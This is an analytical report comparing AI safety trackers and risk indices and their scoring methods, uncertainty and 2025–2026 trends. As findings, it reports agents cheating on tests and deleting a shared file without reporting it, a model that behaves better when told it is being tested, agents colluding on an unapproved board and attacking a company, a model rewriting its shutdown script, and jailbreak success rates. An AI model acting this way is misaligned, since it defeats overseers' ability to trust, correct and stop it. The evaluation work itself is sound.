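Such agreement becomes rarer as tests are added. If two models' results on different tests were unrelated, the same model would win both of two tests half the time, but all of seven tests only once in 64 comparisons. In practice, strong models tend to do well on most tests, so the true figure is higher. But with many benchmarks, a publisher will often have to either report that two models can't be ranked or choose weights and defend them.

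### Ranges of uncertainty

Concordia AI's summary of the first report gives the indices and their increases without margins of error. Some margins would be wide, because scores on tests as short as CyBench depend a lot on chance.

Errors in the two scores carry through to the index, and the formula determines how much they matter. Suppose every capability and safety score in the two-model example has a standard error of five points, and the errors are independent. Under multiplication, A's index is 18 with a standard error of about 4.6, and B's is 20 with a standard error of about 3.2. The gap of two points is much smaller than its standard error of 5.6, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that A is really the riskier model. Under averaging, the gap is ten points with a standard error of five, so that ranking is more certain, though this doesn't show that averaging is the right formula.

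Under multiplication, most of the uncertainty in A's index comes from its safety score. A five-point error in safety shifts the index by 4.5 points, while the same error in capability shifts it by only one. A publisher that uses multiplication should therefore focus on measuring safety precisely for strong models with good safeguards.

Random error also pushes up the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far, because the record holder tends to be a model whose errors fell on the high side. If 20 models all had a true index of 40 and each measurement had a standard error of 4, the highest measured index would be about 47 or 48 on average. With 50 such models, it would be about 49. The record would rise as the platform added models, even if none was more dangerous than the last. Retesting each record holder with fresh questions would remove most of this effect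 with little extra testing.

The choice of scales, weights and formula adds uncertainty to an index beyond that due to chance. Nardo and colleagues recommend recalculating the index many times with different choices and publishing the range of ranks that each item receives. In the table, model C comes first under both rules, while model A moves between second place and a tie for last. Publishing those ranges would be more honest than publishing only a score with a decimal point.

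The attack a tester assumes can change the index more than either source of error. Model A's index went from 18 to 63 when its safety fell by 50 points, a change about ten times as large as the standard error. Tse and colleagues advise developers to report wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, because nobody yet knows how well safety training will hold up once users modify the weights.

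## Trackers that score models by other rules

Concordia AI combines capability and safety scores, but three other organisations use different methods. The Center for AI Safety averages six behavioural tests into one ranking, Gray Swan publishes a separate failure rate for each hazard, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory checks whether models have crossed set warning lines.

### The AI Dashboard's average of six tests

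The Center for AI Safety runs all the tests on its AI Dashboard itself. The dashboard's Risk Index consisted of six tests at its launch in late 2025.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is on biology questions that could serve research or weapons |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model withstands jailbreaks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | How overconfident the model is on very hard academic questions |
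| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give false answers |
| Machiavelli | Whether the model schemes and deceives in text-based stories |
| TextQuests Harm | How often the model takes intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

The index is the plain average of the six results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, so the choice of tests largely determines what it measures. Virology is the only weapons-related subject. No test deals specifically with chemical weapons or measures hacking skill, while the two tests set in fiction make up a third of the result. A model's behavior in a game may show how it pursues a goal when ruthlessness is rewarded, or it may just show that the model has detected that it is playing a game.

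The dashboard ranks capability separately from risk. One leaderboard averages five text benchmarks, covering skills such as coding, systems administration and expert reasoning. The other averages five vision benchmarks, covering skills such as navigation and intuitive physics. These are general abilities, although coding and systems administration are also useful for hacking. At launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first on both capability leaderboards but only ninth on the Risk Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and had the best risk score, 33.6. Because the dashboard doesn't combine capability and risk into one score, readers could see that Gemini was slightly more capable than Claude but clearly less safe.

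Capability still affects the Risk Index through some of its tests. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer on Humanity's Last Exam and gets 20% right, so its confidence is 70 points too high. If its successor states the same confidence but gets 60% right, the gap shrinks to 30 points. If the gap enters the average unchanged, the Risk Index falls by almost seven points, although the new model is no more cautious.

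The centre's own researchers, including its director, Dan Hendrycks, had described this problem more generally in *Safetywashing* (2024). Across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. The launch results suggest that the dashboard mostly avoids this, since the most capable model ranked ninth on risk. This would be easier to judge if the centre also showed the ranking without the miscalibration test.

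Like any average, the index can also hide a serious failure. A model could score about 33 by failing only the virology and jailbreak tests or only the two sets of games, though the danger would be very different.

The dashboard's ranking at launch is out of date. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and the dashboard's ranking of late-2026 models remains unconfirmed. Claude Opus 4.5's first place is no evidence about its successors, because one round of training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

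### The Frontier Hazard Tracker's separate rates

Gray Swan reports its results test by test. In early December 2026, its tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, covering four areas of catastrophic risk and five of general risk, such as bias and data protection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the launch date as 1 December, though some of the model reports have earlier dates.

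The misuse rates below are the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. Some attacks are a single message and others are spread over a conversation. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

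Gray Swan does not show a single score for each model. A fair overall score would be hard to calculate because the models have not all been tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon has 8. The two misuse benchmarks cover 54 models, and the cheating benchmark covers only 20.

An overall score would also hide cases where the ranking of companies reverses from one risk to another. OpenAI's models do better than Google's on all three measures in the table. But Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. A company that wants an agent to handle email from strangers might reasonably care more about that result than about results on chemical weapons.

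These low rates are less reassuring because an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting help with biological weapons after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. One patient person could make that many attempts, and Faisal reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

Results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL show how much the counting rule matters. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, attackers broke through in 11.4% of attempts, the worst result of 24 models. On the prompt injection benchmark, Faisal reports 94.3% for 15 attempts. This is probably the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, or about 17% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The two tests use different attacks, but much of the gap between 11.4% and 94.3% could come from the number of attempts.

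The contest also shows that attacking skill varies widely. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up early. Still, an average over all attempts probably understates what the best attackers can do, and developers should worry about them most. The contest counts every user message as an attempt, so its rates may not be comparable with those of the benchmarks, where an attack can take a whole conversation.

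### How the tracker measures cheating

In the cheating test Faisal describes, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and testers repeat every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

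The file was a small loss. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the argument for testing such behaviour is that the same habit could do much more damage when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites some evidence for this from research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

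OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The maker alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than the best Gemini 4 model.

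The order of the first few models could easily change in a repeat of the test because the gaps between them are small. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. In a sample of that size, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be roughly one cheating run, and its true rate could be as high as 4%. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

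A cheating rate also depends on how tempting the testers make the shortcuts. Other groups are building their own tests. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) discusses a new benchmark of how often models cheat, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early results from another. On the second benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's test. Neither pair of figures estimates how often the models cheat in normal use.

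peralice also found a reason to doubt low rates. In one environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is one environment, and the author calls the work very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% is probably too low, and the comparison with models that don't recognise them is unfair to those models.

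The rates can also go out of date without a new release. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has a benchmark called BioTIER, with 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to catastrophic. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that a model can answer the same prompts differently on different days, so the group now repeats the test regularly. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A report from launch week is therefore usually a fair guide a month later, but only retesting can show which models are the exceptions.

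Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, according to Faisal. But it also sells private tests to developers, and it is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nemotron's poor results suggest that the partnership has not made Gray Swan's scoring more lenient. A partner could still influence which tests are chosen in the future, and readers would find that harder to notice than a generous score.

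### Private and public test items

Keeping test items private, as Gray Swan does, matters more for a test of safeguards than for a test of dangerous skills. Leaked prompts from a refusal test can make models look safer than they are, while leaked answers to a hacking test make them look more dangerous, which is an error on the side of caution.

Developers may still learn about private items. Testing a closed model requires sending the prompts to the developer's own servers, where the company could record them. A developer that buys private testing from Gray Swan may also learn what Gray Swan's attacks look like and prepare for similar ones. A publisher can reduce both problems by regularly replacing some of the items, though this makes scores harder to compare over time.

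The bigger problem with secrecy is that readers can't check the questions. For example, whether deleting a shared file counts as cheating depends on what the agent knew about the other team and what its instructions allowed. If a test is public, critics can read the scenario and object. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model and environment under a free licence, so outsiders can check the averages and try other weights. They still have to take the company's word that each scenario is fair and each run is marked correctly.

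Some publishers use both public tests and their own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. If a model does well on the public tests but badly on the publisher's own, the public prompts may have leaked, but the gap doesn't prove it because the adversarial test is also harder. To isolate the effect of leaks, a publisher would need public and private items of the same type and difficulty.

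The AI Dashboard relies heavily on publicly described benchmarks, including MASK and Machiavelli. This makes its results easier to question and reproduce than Gray Swan's, but also easier for a developer to improve without making the model safer in general.

### Yellow lines, red lines and zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) starts from outcomes instead of scores. It sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes, then draws yellow lines by working out concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Each scenario combines a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability. For example, a criminal group might have access to an agent that can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

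The lines sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can deploy a green model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

The July 2025 report applied this system to 18 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. No model was in the red zone.

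| Risk area | Where the models fell in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
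| Collusion | No zone |

The danger in the test for uncontrolled research and development is a model that appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing a different one. In self-replication, an agent copies its own weights and software to another machine without human supervision. The strategic deception tests cover sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to hide what it can do.

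On biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer claim would need a more detailed study of the threats. A numerical index would have given each model a score despite this uncertainty. The drawback is that a developer can't tell from "not ruled out" whether it needs the stronger protections. A cautious developer would treat the model as yellow until someone showed otherwise.

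The laboratory tested collusion by having several agents cooperate in fraud, but gave it no zone. Collusion arises between agents, and the laboratory decided that a model's capability alone could not determine the risk. Every index that scores models individually has this problem. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, and agents from the same evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss behaviour that depends on contact between agents.

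Zones also hide movement within them. The July 2025 report found that safety scores in cyber offence had gradually declined among newly released models, yet every model was still below the yellow line. Someone who read only the zones would have missed this decline, even though the yellow line is supposed to give early warning.

The recommended responses are not binding either. Most of the tested models were rated yellow for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment, but they were already in public use. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight models, and nobody can restrict how people deploy weights they have already downloaded. A zone rating is most useful before release, when only the developer and its chosen testers have the model.

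### The February 2026 update

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the report, covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2. Neither this list nor the earlier one includes any of the laboratory's own models. The headline findings describe new experiments and countermeasures but do not sort models into zones, so the zones of the 13 models remain unconfirmed.

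Several of the findings are still relevant to the old verdicts. Newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion, an area where most models had already been rated yellow. Training models to resist manipulation cut the measured shifts in opinion by up to 62%. In the deception tests, Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated topics when only 1% to 5% of their training examples were faulty. A developer could therefore accidentally move a model towards the yellow zone by training it on a small amount of bad data.

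For cyber offence, the researchers ran CyBench, a set of hacking competition tasks that Concordia AI also uses, and expanded their own test of autonomous attacks to 32 environments. Models quickly solved the easy and medium CyBench tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. This limit may not have lasted long, since by October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the flaws in its developer's test, although that test measured a narrower skill.

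The update left out biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least sure of its verdict. The laboratory's statement that it could not rule out the yellow zone is therefore still based on models from mid-2025. In June 2026, its *Publications* page listed nothing newer than the F1.5 safety report. The two reports were seven months apart, and several generations of models can appear in that time before anyone checks them against the lines.

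### A ranking, a rate or a verdict

Of the three designs, only the AI Dashboard directly ranks models by overall behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first at launch with a score of 33.6, but a buyer can't tell from its rank or score whether that level of risk is acceptable.

Separate failure rates are more useful for planning. If a service expected 1,000 jailbreak attempts about biological weapons in a year, and the attackers were like Gray Swan's, about 29 would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra and 62 against Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can also turn the rates into a verdict by choosing a limit. If the limit is 5% for both chemical and biological misuse, Astra and Sol pass and Neon fails, while only Astra passes if it is 3%.

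Nobody can work out a model's biological failure rate from an average of six tests or from a yellow label. But Gray Swan leaves its readers to choose the limit, and most of them know less than the company does about what a successful jailbreak would let an attacker do.

The Shanghai laboratory makes that judgement for the reader and attaches a response to it. This helps most with decisions about a whole class of models. A regulator deciding whether all leading models need stronger biological safeguards could use a yellow verdict, and might not care about the difference between 2.9% and 6.2%. A company choosing between Astra and Neon would learn nothing from seeing both in the same zone.

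## What the scores show from 2025 to 2026

A publisher that repeats its tests on every new model can show whether the danger is growing, as well as how current models compare. Concordia AI has announced three sets of trend findings since it launched its platform.

| Report | Announced | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | Late 2025 | Record Risk Indices rose by 17% to 50% in a year, depending on the domain |
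| 2026 Q1 | 29 May 2026 | Safeguards against misuse improved, while loss-of-control safety stagnated |
| Version 2.0 update | 12 August 2026 | Risk indices rose severalfold, and multiple models crossed a key threshold |

It is unconfirmed whether the series includes a report for the fourth quarter of 2025. Between late May and the end of October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter announced no separate report for the second or third quarter. The figures behind the two 2026 findings are also unconfirmed, so only the first report's trend can be broken down in detail.

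### Record highs in the first report

Concordia AI measured the first year's trend by the cumulative maximum, which is the highest Risk Index recorded to date. This maximum rose in all four domains, and models from the past year set every new high.

| Domain | Rise in the record | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | Top scores rose on all three main tests | No hacking-specific test among the main findings |
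| Biology | 38% | Some models passed human experts on two of three tests | Only 15% of models scored above 80 on SOSBench-Bio |
| Chemistry | 17% | Tested knowledge rose slightly | Refusal rates hardly improved |
| Loss of control | 50% | No capability test among the main findings | 30% of models scored below 50 for honesty |

Cyber offence has the clearest capability figures. The top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on the knowledge quiz WMDP-Cyber and from 55.4 to 91.7 on Meta's test of exploiting small programs. On CyBench it rose from 25.0 to 40.0, equivalent to solving six more hacking tasks. The unweighted average of these three top scores rose by 47%. Since the record Risk Index rose by only 31%, better capability could account for the whole increase, even if safeguards improved a little.

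Under the multiplication rule, the illustrative formula in which the index equals capability times the share of harmful requests that get through, the two parts combine like this:

1 + rise in index = (1 + rise in capability) × (1 + change in the share getting through)

A 31% rise in the index and a 47% rise in capability would mean the share getting through fell by about 11%. This is only a rough estimate, because Concordia AI's formula is unconfirmed and the model with the highest Risk Index may not be the one with the best hacking scores.

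In chemistry, the record score rose by 17%, although neither half of the index seems to have changed much. A single model with ordinary chemical knowledge and very weak refusals could have set the record without any change in the other models, since a quarter of models refused fewer than 40% of the harmful chemistry requests.

The loss-of-control score rose 50%, which is the largest increase of the four and the hardest to explain. Models may have become more capable of acting on their own, or the record-holding model may have been less honest than earlier ones. A developer would respond to the first problem by tightening limits on what agents can access, and to the second by changing training.

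Reasoning models probably caused part of the rise across domains, because they were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. If a developer's older model scores 45 on capability and its first reasoning model scores 65, and both score 60 on safety, the index rises from 18 to 26. That 44% increase is about as large as those Concordia AI reported. But a developer can switch to reasoning models only once. Later reasoning models have clearly improved and may keep improving, but anyone who forecasts by extending the 2025 curve is assuming that something else will replace the gain from the switch.

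### The paths of model families

The first report followed families of models to show what happened within each company, which the record doesn't show. Its main findings described seven of these families.

| Family | Developer | Path of the Risk Index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | Low and steady in all four domains |
| Claude | Anthropic | Low and steady in all four domains |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Early spike, then a fall, in cyber offence, biology and chemistry |
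| Qwen | Alibaba | The same |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | The same |
| Grok | xAI | Sharp rise in loss of control |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Steep rise in biology |

The index stayed flat for GPT and Claude while the skills of both families grew, which suggests that their safeguards improved about as fast as their skills. When the index is calculated by multiplication, a model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 80 has an index of 12. If its successor scores 75 on capability, its safety score must rise to 84 to keep the index at 12.

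The falls in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax indices also point to better safeguards, since developers rarely release a successor that is worse at most tasks. Some outside evidence supports this for DeepSeek. Its score in the US government's CyBench results more than doubled between the original R1 and V3.1, over roughly the period when its cyber index peaked and fell. Unless extra refusals lowered its capability results, the fall must have come from the safety half of the index.

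The improvement doesn't seem to have protected DeepSeek's models against determined attackers. FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards of the April 2026 version of V4 Pro in nearly every attempt. DeepSeek may have let its safeguards weaken between 2025 and 2026, or the earlier gains may have applied mainly to the fixed questions and jailbreak methods in Concordia AI's tests. A rise in the Safety Score is consistent with both explanations, so a test that uses new attacks is needed to distinguish between them.

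Other publishers' results from 2026 fit the first report's picture of GPT, Claude and Grok better. GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 resisted FAR.AI's jailbreaks, but Grok 4.5 did not. Grok 4.7 also cheated often on Gray Swan's test, which the company lists under loss of control. This cheating makes it less likely that the rise Concordia AI saw was an accident of one honesty benchmark, though it doesn't directly confirm the rise because cheating on a task is different from lying under pressure.

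It is still unconfirmed whether the seven families stayed on these paths in Concordia AI's own 2026 results. Hunyuan's path is the least certain. A steep rise in its biology index could mean that Tencent's models were catching up with competitors in skill, or that they were answering more harmful questions. Later evidence from other publishers is mostly about other companies.

### What a record leaves out

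By the end of the first report's period, the biology index was low or falling in five of the seven families, but the biology record had risen by 38%. The record is a cumulative maximum, so it rises when one model sets a new high, and lower scores can't bring it down. If one of the early spikes in the DeepSeek or Qwen family set a record, the record would have stayed at that height after the company released a safer model.

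Whether this is a fault depends on what happens to the old model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it for years, so it makes sense for the cumulative maximum to include a dangerous one indefinitely. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, after which hardly anyone can misuse it, but the cumulative maximum still counts it. A second line showing the highest index among models that people can still use would correct this, and unlike the cumulative maximum, it could go down.

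The record holders have not been confirmed, but Grok and Hunyuan are plausible candidates for loss of control and biology because their indices rose steeply in those domains. If they are the record holders, the two largest increases in the report could each come from one company's decisions. Policymakers might then achieve more by talking to those companies than by regulating the whole industry.

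Chance probably explains only a small part of the four increases. If every model had a true index of 40 and each measurement had a standard error of 4, testing 50 models instead of 5 would raise the expected record by about 10%, less than any of the four increases. With a standard error of 8, the rise would be 18%, enough to explain the whole increase in chemistry but well below the increases in cyber offence, biology and loss of control.

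The median index would usefully supplement the record by showing whether a typical model had become more dangerous. Concordia AI did report safety figures for the whole field, such as the share of models that scored above 80 on each test, and these showed weak safeguards across much of the industry. But most of them describe a single point in time, so they don't show a trend.

### Safeguards and loss of control part ways

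In the first report, the records in all four domains moved in the same direction. By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI described risk trends as "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety in loss of control stagnated.

This reversed one of the first report's more discouraging findings. Concordia AI had found minimal improvement in chemistry refusals over the year to late 2025, and reasoning models had been much more capable but not correspondingly safer. If the improvement in misuse safeguards extended to chemistry, as seems likely, developers had started to make progress within about two quarters. The new finding on loss of control mostly confirmed the old one. Only four models had scored above 80 for honesty in the first report, and later scores showed no sign of a general improvement.

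Other researchers had also seen safeguards improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update that November, found that models were becoming more resistant to attacks, although attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If attempts are independent, Gray Swan's rates from a year later for help with biological weapons would give an attacker with ten attempts about a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 47% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures come from different attacks and models, so they aren't a measured trend, but they suggest that by late 2026 the best safeguards were a good deal stronger than the typical ones of 2025, and that some leading models were still close to the 2025 level.

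Scores for loss of control may lag because safe behavior in this area is harder to train. A developer can collect thousands of questions about nerve agents and teach a model to refuse them, since refusal is nearly always the right answer. It is much less clear how to write training examples that teach an agent to report its own mistakes or accept being switched off partway through a job. Training that rewards agents for finishing tasks may even discourage both behaviors. DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested months after the first-quarter report, had much better safeguards than its April version but still often rewrote the script meant to shut it down.

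The Risk Index can rise even when safeguards improve. Under multiplication, a model that scores 60 for both capability and safety has an index of 24. If its successor scores 75 on capability, its safety score must reach 68 to keep the index at 24. If safety rises only to 65, the index increases to about 26. In loss of control, where safety was not improving, any growth in capability would have raised the index with no offset from safety.

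### The severalfold rise of August 2026

Less than eleven weeks after the first-quarter report, Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold. It is unconfirmed when the rise began and which domains it covers, so it is hard to compare with the earlier figures. At the first report's pace, a record would take about 2.7 years to triple in loss of control, 3.4 years in biology, 4.1 years in cyber offence and seven years in chemistry. If the rise announced in August took place within a year or so, either risk had started growing much faster or something about the measurement had changed.

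The two announcements of 2026 can both be right, because safeguards can improve for most models while the record index rises sharply. Suppose ten models all score 60 on capability and 60 on safety, giving each an index of 24 under multiplication. A year later, nine of their successors score 70 on capability and 80 on safety, for an index of 14. The tenth scores 85 on capability and 20 on safety, for an index of 68. The average safety score has risen from 60 to 74 and the average index has fallen from 24 to about 19, but the record has almost tripled.

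The August finding that multiple models crossed the threshold makes it less likely that one careless developer was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the models came from several companies or were versions of the same model. A developer that releases a large, a small and a cheaper model from the same training work could put all three past a threshold with a single set of weak safeguards.

The old tests also limit how much an index can grow. If the scale stops at 100, an index can triple only if it starts at 33 or lower. In cyber offence, the top scores in the first report averaged 73. With constant safeguards and the multiplication rule, greater capability could raise the index of a model at that level by at most 37%. A record holder with weaker skills would have more room, but even one that started at 50 could only double. A severalfold rise on those tests would therefore require a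 record holder with much worse safeguards than the last one, or a formula in which the index grows faster than capability.

### New tests and old models

Version 2.0 may have changed the tests, the formula or both, and each change affects the trend differently. In the next example, a 2025 model scores 70 on capability, a 2026 model scores 90, and both score 80 on safety. The index follows the multiplication rule.

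| How the publisher scores them | 2025 model | 2026 model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests for both | 14 | 18 | Up 29% |
| Harder capability tests for both | 3 | 12 | Fourfold rise |
| Harder safety tests for both | 49 | 63 | Up 29% |
| Old tests for the 2025 model, harder safety tests for the 2026 model | 14 | 63 | 4.5-fold rise |
| Old tests for the 2025 model, harder capability tests for the 2026 model | 14 | 12 | Down 14% |

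The harder capability tests lower the models' capability scores to 15 and 60. The harder safety tests lower both safety scores from 80 to 30, a drop about as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's under adaptive attack.

The second and fourth rows both show severalfold rises, but for different reasons. In the second row, the publisher tested both models the same way, and the harder tests revealed a difference in skill that the old, nearly saturated tests had hidden. That rise reflects a real increase in dangerous capability. In the fourth row, most of the rise comes from the new safety tests, and the 2026 model would score almost as badly if it had exactly the same skills as the 2025 model.

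A publisher can separate the two by scoring the old record holder under both methods. The apparent rise is then the product of a real change and an effect of the method:

apparent rise = (new model ÷ old model, both on the new method) × (old model on the new method ÷ old model on the old method)

In the fourth row, the real change is 63/49, or 1.29, and the effect of the method is 49/14, or 3.5. Their product is 4.5. This calculation requires only one extra number, the old record holder's score under the new method.

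That number remains unconfirmed for Concordia AI's platform, as does whether version 2.0 rescored the models from 2025 at all. The headline therefore doesn't show how much of the severalfold rise would remain under a constant method. If Concordia AI did rescore the older models, the rise is probably a better guide to the change in measured risk than the first report's percentages were. If it compared new scores with old ones, the rise could come mostly from the change in version.

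A publisher can rescore old models under a new formula using the results it already has, but adding new benchmarks requires running those models again. It can always do this for an open-weight model if it has kept a copy. Developers of closed models often retire old versions, and the publisher has to leave out any it can no longer access. If the missing models include the old record holder, the constant-method record for 2025 will be too low and the rise since then will be overstated.

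The threshold has the same problem. In the example, neither model would cross a threshold of 40 under the old tests, but both would under the harder safety tests. A headline saying that two models had crossed it would be accurate, even though the 2025 model had not become more dangerous. Readers would need to know whether older models also cross the threshold under version 2.0, and whether the threshold itself is new.

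Even if the method stays the same, the ratio of the later score to the earlier one depends on where the scale sets zero. This matters more for a severalfold rise than for a rise of 17%, because a severalfold rise usually starts near zero, where a small shift in the scale changes the ratio most.

Outside evidence makes it quite believable that capability scores rose by large multiples. UK AISI found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose more than fivefold in about two years from late 2023. On software tasks that take a person about an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 40%, at least an eightfold increase. UK AISI also reported that models had overtaken experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and that in 2025 a model completed some cyber tasks meant for people with ten years of experience for the first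 time.

These results come from a different tester using different tests, so they are good evidence that dangerous skills were growing quickly before Concordia AI changed its platform. Like Concordia AI's records, the institute's charts follow the best model so far, so they can't show a decline. They also cover only capability, so they can't confirm a rise in risk that depends on safeguards getting weaker.

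The August scores may already be out of date for several Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813, whose number appears to stand for 13 August, was probably released too late for the 12 August update. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter covered Moonshot AI's attempt to limit the hacking skills of its new Kimi model and DeepSeek's work to stop agents from cheating. If such measures work, they should lower some family indices in a later report, but the record will stay the same.

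### Open-weight and proprietary models

The first report found that open-weight models were generally similar to proprietary ones in both capability and safety, though the most capable models were mostly proprietary. Biology was an exception, with open-weight models scoring notably lower. Concordia AI's summary didn't specify whether this meant lower capability, weaker safeguards or both. Lower capability would reduce a model's Risk Index, but weaker safeguards would raise it.

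Open-weight and proprietary models can have the same average score even when the best proprietary models are ahead. Many models far below the frontier lowered the proprietary group's average. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best proprietary ones in late 2025, and by July 2026 the British institute estimated the lag on cyber tests at four to seven months. A capability level first seen in a proprietary model therefore tends to appear within a few quarters in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

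More recent evidence goes against the finding on safety. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reported that leading models differed widely in how they behave as autonomous agents and that open-weight models did worst. The tracker is almost certainly Gray Swan's, which had launched the day before. On Gray Swan's cheating test, all four open-weight models cheated far more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

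That result doesn't quite overturn the first report, because Concordia AI mainly measured refusals and honesty in 2025, while Gray Swan measured how agents behaved in late 2026. Four models are also a small sample. The two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are both proprietary, so the developer may matter more than whether the weights are open. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed and also seem to put the most work into preventing this kind of behaviour. Without them, the proprietary group would look much worse. A fair comparison would match models of similar capability and count each developer once. It is unconfirmed whether Concordia AI still found parity in its 2026 reports.

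Parity in test scores also means less for an open-weight model, because the tests measure it only as the developer released it. Concordia AI's own study of V4 Pro found a large difference between the model with guardrails and without them. If the platform's 2025 scores came from hosted services with filters, the finding of parity was too favorable to open-weight models. If they came from models without filters, it arguably underrated the hosted versions of open-weight models, and comparing them with closed models behind filters put the open-weight models at a disadvantage.

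Developers have begun to decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approvals for online service and for releasing the weights. The policy also refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so Concordia AI, which scores DeepSeek's models, has also influenced the rules DeepSeek applies to them. Concordia AI's newsletter had already noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September.

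If this practice spreads, an index will need to record both the date people could first use a model online and the date they could download it. A trend line based only on the first date would show the risk from open weights arriving too early and would include models whose weights were never released.

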